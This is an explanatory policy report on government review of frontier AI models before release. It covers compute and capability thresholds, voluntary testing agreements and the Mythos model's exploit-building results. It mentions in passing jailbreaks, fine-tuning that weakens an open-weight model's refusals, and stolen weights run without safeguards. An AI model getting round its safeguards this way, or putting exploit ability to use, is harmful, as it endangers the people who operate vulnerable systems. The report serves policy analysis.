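# Government review of AI models before release: is clearance becoming the default?

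## What is pre-release government review, and what would make it the default?

In pre-release government review, a government body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it to the public. The United Kingdom and the United States set up bodies for this work in 2023 and 2024, and since 2026 the strongest American models have usually gone to government testers before launch. No US statute requires this testing. Two events in the summer of 2026 illustrate the dispute over how far the practice binds developers.

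On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), bars anyone from reading the framework as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Five weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the "green light" for a broad launch of its model GPT-5.6, after government testing and meetings with officials. A White House official rejected that phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

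Both accounts can be accurate. No licensing law prevented OpenAI from launching more widely in June, but the company limited the launch to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it did not believe such a process should become "the long-term default". Whether it has become the default depends on what counts as approval, and "review" can refer to several quite different arrangements.

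### Four steps, from notification to clearance

The lightest arrangement is notification. The developer tells officials, for instance, that it is training a large model or what its own safety tests found, but officials get no access to the model.

With access for testing, the developer lets government testers use the model before launch, so they can run their own experiments without having to rely on the company's account.

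In an advisory review, the testers report their findings to the developer and recommend changes. The developer decides how to respond and when to launch.

Clearance is a government decision that the release has to wait for, whether or not a law says so.

Testers may do exactly the same work whether they are advising on a release or clearing it. The difference is who controls the launch date, which is hard to see from outside. If a company fixes the problems that testers found and launches on schedule, an observer cannot tell whether it would have launched over the testers' objection, and the company may not know either.

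Clearance in this sense is broader than licensing, which is a legal rule that forbids release without a permit. A licensing law normally also specifies who decides and on what grounds. Clearance can also exist de facto, when no law requires it but the developer waits for officials' agreement because the consequences of launching without it would be too serious.

American oversight of genetically engineered crops combines mandatory approval with voluntary consultation. If a new substance in a plant differs significantly from what people already eat, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may treat it as a food additive, which needs approval before sale. For most engineered varieties, though, consultation is voluntary. The developer submits a summary of its safety assessment, FDA staff look for unresolved questions such as new toxins or allergens, and the exchange ends with a letter stating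 that the agency has no questions. The letter is formally advice, and the developer stays legally responsible for the food. Even so, according to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, developers "routinely participate" before they go to market. The American Seed Trade Association's *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025) counts about 200 completed consultations, and the association understands that nearly all transgenic food varieties on the market went through one.

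Some critics think the US already has something similar for AI, with fewer protections. The libertarian Cato Institute calls the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Cato also opposes formal licensing, but argues that a regime set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons, allow appeals and keep officials within defined powers. The progressive Center for American Progress describes the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This worry predates the order. Lawfare reported that Trump called off a planned signing in May after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks relayed industry fears that voluntary review could become de facto licensing.

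The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of licensing and points to nearly the opposite weakness, that the scheme could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The two weaknesses are unlikely to occur together, because few developers will refuse if refusal brings retaliation, and the scheme is not a disguised licence if they can refuse freely. Which weakness the scheme has therefore depends largely on what happens to developers who refuse.

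### Frontier models, weights and safeguards

Governments have concentrated on frontier models, which are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the best in existence. The Center for American Progress calls this a "moving" benchmark. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary next year. The "covered frontier model" of Executive Order 14409 is a narrower category that depends on a model's ability in cyber operations.

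An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers add safeguards to prevent harmful use. Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI trained that model to refuse certain requests, runs filters that flag suspected cyber or biological misuse in real time, and monitors accounts to tell malicious users from security researchers. The company also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around the safeguards. A government reviewer can therefore examine both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

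Whether a model can be withdrawn after release depends on how the developer releases it. In a hosted release, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can open access in stages, tighten a filter overnight, or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a Commerce Department ban on their use by foreign nationals, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported.

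In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for download. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing* gives the example of GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, which businesses can download for free, adapt with further training and run themselves. Filters and account monitoring on the developer's servers don't cover these copies. The copies keep the model's trained refusals, but users can weaken them with further training. An order to the developer cannot recall copies that users have already downloaded.

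Timing thus matters far more for open-weight models, because a review can keep them out of circulation only if it happens before the weights are published. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous after launch, officials can still press for its withdrawal, though it may already have caused harm.

### Voluntary pledges and the first institutes, 2023 to 2025

The American practice began in July 2023, when seven leading companies voluntarily pledged to put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the pledge applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" (CNAS, 2023), so it did not cover a model that only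 equalled the best one.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a legal duty. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. They had to report

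- planned and current training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer used mainly biological sequence data. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported in January 2024 that the administration was starting to enforce the duty, although companies did not yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. On the scale above, the duty was only notification, even though it was compulsory, because the four steps measure how involved a government is in the release decision, not whether the law compels developers to take part.

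At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government under Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its first task, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to quickly set up the means to test new models before they launched. Sunak argued that the public should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", in the words of a UK government press release, and announced an agreement to test models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as parties to the Bletchley session on testing.

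The US AI Safety Institute followed in February 2024 (Nextgov, *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and it planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements had no legal force. The Congressional Research Service adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover other frontier developers.

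Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and so did its agreements with AI companies, which no court could enforce. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it had renegotiated the two existing agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

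### Five signs of a default

Clearance is the default if a developer with a new frontier model expects to wait for the government unless it has a special reason not to. Whether that is so can be settled by five observable signs, rather than by an official denial or a headline about an approval.

1. All leading developers take part. If one major company can skip review and launch anyway, review is a choice that the others happen to make. The test has to cover models as well as companies, since a developer might submit its flagship and release a slightly weaker model unseen.

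2. Release waits for the result. It is not enough that testing comes before launch. The best evidence comes from cases in which testing and the company's schedule collided, because only there can an outsider see which gave way.

3. Refusal or a bad result has a cost. The cost might be a legal order, a lost government contract or damage to a company's reputation. A developer can refuse to submit a model, or submit it and launch against the testers' advice, and a government might punish one of these and tolerate the other. If neither carries any cost, the review ends in advice, however politely companies follow it.

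4. Developers know the trigger in advance. A published figure such as 10^26 operations lets a company work out for itself, before training starts, whether a rule applies. A secret threshold does so only for the companies that officials choose to tell. Where nobody can predict which model the government will want to hold, officials are bargaining case by case, and the outcome of one case is a poor guide to the next.

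5. The practice would survive a change of officials. Statutes are hard to repeal, and permanent staff and signed agreements can outlast a president, as CAISI's did. An arrangement that rests on telephone calls between a few advisers and chief executives may end when the advisers leave.

Waiting and the consequences of refusal show whether a government is giving clearance at all, while participation, a known trigger and durability show whether clearance has become routine. A government could therefore forcibly stop a single model without making clearance the default, and every company could routinely submit its models for review that is only advisory.

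The FDA's crop consultations show what such a routine can look like once established. Nearly all developers take part. The agency published its policy in 1992, and the programme has run under every administration since the first consultation ended in 1994. Its main weakness is that no law penalises a developer merely for skipping a voluntary consultation, although the FDA can act against unsafe food. The seed association lists other reasons to consult the agency, including confidence among the businesses that handle the crop, less regulatory uncertainty and some credibility abroad. Pressure from customers and foreign markets may therefore partly substitute for a legal penalty.

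## How do compute and capability thresholds decide which models are reviewed?

Governments use two kinds of threshold to choose which models to examine. A compute threshold depends on the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do in tests, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The European Union, California and New York use compute thresholds in their laws on frontier models, while Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold. The choice affects whether developers know in advance that officials will want to see a model.

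In the US, developers that cross the compute thresholds in state law take on duties such as publishing a safety framework, but they don't have to hand the model to the government. Of the US triggers, only the order's capability threshold feeds into government testing before release.

### Counting operations

Training adjusts a model's weights through an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Engineers call the total training compute and measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations. (FLOP per second is a speed, and policy papers often confuse the two.) The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models let a developer work out the total from its hardware:

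C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the training run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

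The run reaches about 31 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and three times the 10^26 threshold in US texts. It passes the first after about three days and the second after about 29. Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to predict, but it would have to fall below 13% to keep this run under 10^26. A developer planning such a run therefore knows before training starts which thresholds it will cross.

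Deciding what to include in the count is harder. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models for sovereign AI, applies the EU formula to each stage of training. During reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks, the developers used 32 additional chips to run a second language model that did the scoring, and they counted those chips as a separate block. Such choices matter more as developers shift computing power from the first stage, pretraining on large amounts of text, to the later stages, known as post-training.

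Outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute. The research group Epoch AI works from the model's size and training data, or from its hardware and training time. Where a developer publishes none of these, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch's mid-2025 list put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. By May 2026 Epoch was tracking the same model above 10^26, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

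### Where the lines are

| Text | Status | Compute line | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25, which creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office can designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Stricter duties if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
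| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress, text of July 2026 | More than 10^26, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | None | A classified score for cyber ability |

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, shows that California's law has two tiers. It applies to every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for large developers. CSIS's account describes only the high-revenue group, so the two state laws look almost identical there.

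The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, is a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte. It calls a developer "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Both conditions must hold, so a start-up that has spent $12 billion but has little revenue would count as "large" or fall outside both tiers, however capable its model is.

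Executive Order 14409 contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to build a classified process for assessing "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered frontier models. The order sets no equivalent trigger for biology or loss of control. Read literally, it would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at helping to design pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

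Counts of models above the compute thresholds vary by source. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models at or above 10^25, plus 22 that it could not rule out. CSIS, using Epoch's tracking, found about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 in May 2026, and only three above 10^26: GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had projected far more above 10^26, with about ten notable models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (range roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Part of the shortfall is probably missing data, since many developers don't publish their compute, but part is real, because developers found ways to improve their models with less compute.

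### The case for compute

Compute is a practical threshold for regulators for three reasons. Developers know how much they will use before training starts, so both they and the regulator can prepare. Regulators can check the amount using chip inventories and data-centre records, which takes little work compared with testing a model. They can also publish the threshold without making it useless, because a developer that uses less compute to stay below it normally ends up with a weaker model.

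The last point depends on a link between compute and ability. That link exists, and Epoch relies on it to estimate compute from benchmark scores. A compute threshold also exempts most small firms and universities from review, because few of them can afford a training run of 10^25 operations.

Where to set the threshold is a judgment call, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give figures. Among those four, outright bans start at 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and licensing or monitoring rules start at 10^22 to 10^25.

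Compute is also easy to check only when training happens in one large, visible place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulated training runs spread over many small sites, each below the size that one proposed treaty would monitor. With a connection of 100 megabits per second between sites, reaching 10^25 operations cost about three times as much as it would in a single data centre, which is a serious expense for a company but not for a state that wants to hide a project. This problem hardly matters for the leading American developers, whose data centres are well known.

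### How capable models end up under the line

More seriously, a developer can reach frontier ability below the compute threshold without hiding anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when running the model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, has a similar effect because the second model gets much of the first one's ability without repeating its training run.

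DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, shows that a strong model can fall well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek built it on its earlier model V3, which it reported training with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. CSIS thinks R1 probably prompted New York legislators to add distilled models to a draft of the RAISE Act, with a separate trigger of $5 million in compute costs. They later removed that provision. CSIS considers the removal reasonable, because a rule that names one technique would miss later ones. But the final law therefore identifies models only by the 10^26 threshold, and a model like R1 falls far below it.

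According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because extra post-training gave a higher return than a bigger pretraining run. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, OpenAI's best model in August 2025 fell outside the American definitions, although a weaker predecessor met them. Conversely, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

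Existing laws do least to address inference, the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. The EU's threshold, Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary code all leave inference out. Customers can add inference compute after release, so a count at the end of training cannot capture it.

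Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, drew the strongest conclusion from such facts in 2024. She argued that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are likely to fail, as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom made a related argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of California's law, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Most later writers criticize thresholds less strongly. Ansari considers compute thresholds necessary for spotting models that might be dangerous, but insufficient on their own.

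### How fast a line goes out of date

Better algorithms erode any fixed line. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time until that ability takes a tenth of the original compute is

t = log 10 / log r.

At a threefold annual gain (r = 3), a common working figure for language models, the compute needed falls tenfold in t = 2.1 years. A model that needed 10^26 operations in mid-2026 would need about 10^25 by late summer 2028 and could then fall below every American compute trigger. The same drop would take 1.4 years at a fivefold annual gain and one year at a tenfold gain.

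The rate in 2026 is hard to determine, but there are signs that it has risen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki showed that the company's pretrained models had improved steeply during the year at predicting unseen text. He attributed this mainly to long-running research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. The curve does not give a value for r, because extra compute and better methods both lower prediction error. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes a reaction from a staff member at the evaluator METR, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

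If AI systems take over the research, algorithmic progress could become much faster. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures such gains in "effective compute", the increase in scale that would have produced the same improvement without any new ideas. It gives a median guess of about a millionfold gain in the first year. No compute threshold would remain useful after a gain that large, but the guess is speculative and much higher than anything yet observed.

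Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the biggest known run used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. Regulators have to lower a threshold every year to keep catching models with the same dangerous ability, but raise it to keep the number of covered models manageable.

The FRONTIER Act lets a new under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years, take account of advances in algorithms, and aim to cover only the models that present catastrophic risk. If an ability that took 10^26 operations comes to take 10^25, the under secretary could publish that finding but would need Congress to lower the threshold. The EU's approach handles this better because its AI Office can designate an individual model below 10^25 operations without changing the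 threshold for other models.

### Prediction error as a trigger

Pachocki's paper also proposes an approach between compute and capability thresholds. Developers would compare models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a pretrained model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and the model that began to produce major mathematical results scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and proposes common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor such models well enough.

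Using this score as a trigger would fix part of the drift problem, because a better algorithm lowers it just as extra compute does. It could also be used before anyone had built a test for the ability in question. But developers can measure it only once training is under way, and it misses the large gains from post-training and longer reasoning. Thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had nearly three years earlier, although it was far more capable.

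Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies train and test on different text and divide it into different units. Microsoft avoided this by running its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test data, divided into the same units, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A regulator would need every developer to accept a common test set and would have to keep that set out of their training data.

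### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold has three parts. The benchmark is a set of tasks, for instance 200 programs with known security flaws. The score summarises the results, perhaps as the share of programs the model breaks into unaided. The cut-off is the score that triggers a review, say 50%. The NSA's actual tasks and figures are secret, so these examples are only illustrative.

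The main advantage of a capability threshold is that it measures the abilities officials are worried about, whether they came from a huge training run, distillation or clever post-training. It therefore covers a small model that can break into hospital networks but not a huge one that can't.

But the score depends heavily on how much effort the testers allow. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a given program on each attempt. If attempts are independent and a success is easy to recognise, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The same model could therefore fall below a 50% cut-off with one attempt and above it with ten. Epoch AI's data suggest that this matters in practice. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, but not on the fourth, which allows five attempts and no outside tools. A usable cut-off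 has to specify the attempts, tools and computing budget along with the score, and officials will have to revise those too as inference gets cheaper.

### Testing a model to learn whether it needs testing

A capability threshold is also circular, because deciding whether a model needs review requires testing it, and testing is a large part of the review. Executive Order 14409 leaves it to the developer to ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The early-access window of up to 30 days applies only to models that meet it. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer, so a slow determination could delay the start of the window.

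This works if developers ask whenever they should. A company with a strong cyber model will usually have run its own tests and will suspect the answer, but it has a commercial reason not to ask about a borderline case. The government could avoid relying on the company's judgement by testing every model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency wants roughly that, though its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Universal access would remove the circularity, but it would also remove most of the purpose of a threshold, which is to select some models for review. It would also be expensive, since Epoch had counted at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations as early as May 2025.

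### The secret cut-off

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finished the framework the order called for. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The White House also would not say who had seen the text, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

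Keeping the test tasks secret is easy to defend. If developers could see them, they could train on them, and the scores would mean little. The tasks might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible. These reasons apply less strongly to the level of ability that triggers a review. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its note on the order that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public can't comment on the criteria, although it normally can on federal standards.

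The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so companies that submit models regularly probably learn roughly where the threshold is. New and foreign developers don't have that experience.

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the US has published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified, so companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tests. The comparison is good but incomplete, because developers can't set a model's hacking ability in advance the way manufacturers set key length. A published capability threshold would have to describe an outcome, such as finding and exploiting a new flaw in a major operating system without human help. Developers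 could check for that themselves, though some borderline cases would be disputed.

### Fixed lines and moving ones

A capability threshold can stay fixed or move with the best models. Definitions of a frontier model usually move, as the one in the 2023 White House pledge does. Executive Order 14409 leaves the choice to the NSA.

A fixed cut-off keeps dangerous abilities under review, since an ability worth reviewing in 2026 can do the same damage in 2027. But the number of models above a fixed cut-off rises quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that pattern holds, anyone can download an ability within about half a year of its first appearance. Holding back an American model at that level then achieves little, because people can use a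 free alternative whose developer didn't need US clearance.

A moving cut-off avoids this waste by limiting review to models that would add to what attackers already have, which keeps the caseload small. Its weakness is that it treats a capability as safe once it is already available. Hospitals and water utilities may take longer than seven months to fix the flaws that last year's models can find, so another model of the same strength, perhaps cheaper or easier to use, can still do harm. A moving cut-off makes more sense for reviews meant to give defenders a head start, provided that officials stop reviewing models at an old capability level only after defenders have had time to respond to it.

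### Compute to select, capability to decide

Because compute and capability thresholds have different weaknesses, most proposals now combine them. In such a design, a published compute threshold selects models for a standard set of tests, and the results decide whether anything further happens. De Mooy suggests a US version in which a public screen based on compute or capability comes before the classified tests. Pistillo and colleagues, cited by Ansari, also want to pair a compute threshold with capability evaluations and monitoring after release. The EU already has part of this design, since its compute threshold creates only a presumption and its AI Office can add models on other grounds.

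The combination removes the circularity, because a developer can tell from its own hardware records that it has to submit a model for testing. It also lets legislators set the compute threshold much lower. When crossing 10^26 brings heavy duties, each model caught unnecessarily puts a large burden on its developer, so legislators have good reason to set the threshold high. If crossing it leads only to a few days of tests, they can set it at 10^25 or below and catch more of the efficient models that a high threshold misses.

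A lower compute threshold would still miss small distilled models, so the rules need a second trigger for review. The simplest is to require developers to submit any model that shows a listed ability in their internal tests, however much compute was used to train it. This depends on developers testing honestly, but hiding a result would then break an explicit rule. Officials also need the power to call in individual models, a power the EU already has.

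Abilities that appear after release need separate treatment, because neither compute thresholds nor the first round of tests covers them. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. Its definition of "substantial modification" includes releasing a model's weights or enabling new kinds of fine-tuning, if the change is significant enough to call for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. The definition would not cover a user who runs the same model for longer or connects it to better tools.

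Executive Order 14409 leaves the agencies free to build the first stage. A published screen used only to tell developers when to come forward would not be the licensing that the order disclaims. It would also let developers outside the small group that already deals with the NSA find out whether the government expects to hear from them.

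## Why do governments want to see models before release?

Executive Order 14409 singles out hacking ability, probably largely because of one model. On 7 April 2026, eight weeks before Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Governments also worry about the economy and about China, but Mythos gave them a concrete example of what they might miss if they waited until release to examine a model.

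### What Mythos could do

A flaw becomes dangerous when someone builds an exploit, a working attack that uses it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could build exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos built 181.

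In a second test, the Anthropic team ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

The attacks were also cheap. In a thousand runs costing under $20,000 in total, Mythos found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over the internet. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

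Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every leading developer is pursuing. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore produce a model that is also better at hacking, so officials can't rely on developers' plans to predict this.

Not every test showed the jump as clearly. On CyberGym, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. That is a solid gain, but much smaller than the gap in Firefox exploits.

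At first the public had only Anthropic's own figures on Mythos, and a company gains attention from a model that sounds formidable. The UK's AI Security Institute then ran its own tests and found that Mythos beat earlier models but could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. The result supports the direction of Anthropic's claims but narrows them, and it shows what a government gains from having its own testers.

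Banks, utilities and hospitals run the operating systems and browsers in which Mythos found flaws, and many can't update quickly because taking a payment system or a water plant's controls offline is disruptive. JPMorganChase was among the 11 organisations that joined Anthropic's defensive programme at launch. On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (those of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that they expected such hacking abilities to be widely available within the year, even if companies restricted their models, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*.

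### The head-start argument

The usual case for delaying a model like Mythos has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model that finds flaws better than existing tools do, and discovers this before launch.
2. It gives the model to organisations that write or run important software, and they search their own systems.
3. They fix the flaws, and their users install the fixes.
4. The developer opens the model to the public. Attackers who run the same searches now find much less.

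Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed this plan. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The independent developer Simon Willison, who had no part in the programme, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that the restriction sounded necessary.

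Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run. They compare AI models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it breaks. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they are now a standard tool for securing open-source code. The danger is in the transition, when attackers may learn to use a new tool faster than defenders can fix the flaws it finds.

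The argument works only if patching is fast. When Anthropic announced Mythos, software makers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had found. The model could search for flaws overnight, but Anthropic had contractors check its reports by hand before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw at most 135 days after reporting it. If attackers get an equally good model six to seven months after Mythos, roughly the lag that Epoch AI measured for open-weight models, a fix that arrives on the 135th day would leave users about seven to eleven weeks to install it.

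A patch may even make things worse for people who don't install it, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. In the Firefox test, for example, Mozilla had already fixed all of the flaws in the next version of the browser, but Mythos's exploits would still have worked against anyone who had not updated.

The head start also ends if the model leaks. A thief with the weights could run Mythos without Anthropic's safeguards, and a stolen list of unpatched flaws would be nearly as useful until the flaws were fixed. Adding partners speeds up the repairs but gives thieves more places to steal from.

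Finally, attackers must not already have an equal model. If they do, holding back the new one mainly handicaps defenders outside the programme. The evidence here is not encouraging. The UK institute thought that comparable models were probably not far behind Mythos, according to the technology site The Decoder. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China either already level or slightly less than a year behind. In late August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals and water plants had only months to prepare, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called this time the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

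Even where all these conditions hold, the argument supports a staged release, which a company can run by itself. Anthropic did so in April, before the order existed. A government can add knowledge of which systems matter most and what foreign attackers can already do, and it can stop one company from ending defenders' head start by launching early. But the order's early-access window lasts at most 30 days, compared with Anthropic's 135. Unless the developer keeps restricting access after the window closes, defenders will have time to find many flaws but not to fix them.

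### When the discovery is mathematical

By autumn 2026, officials were worried about research results as well as products. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. The widely used RSA method, for example, depends on how long it takes to split a very large number into its prime factors. A model that is good at mathematics might find a shortcut. Anthropic's researchers had already used Mythos to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

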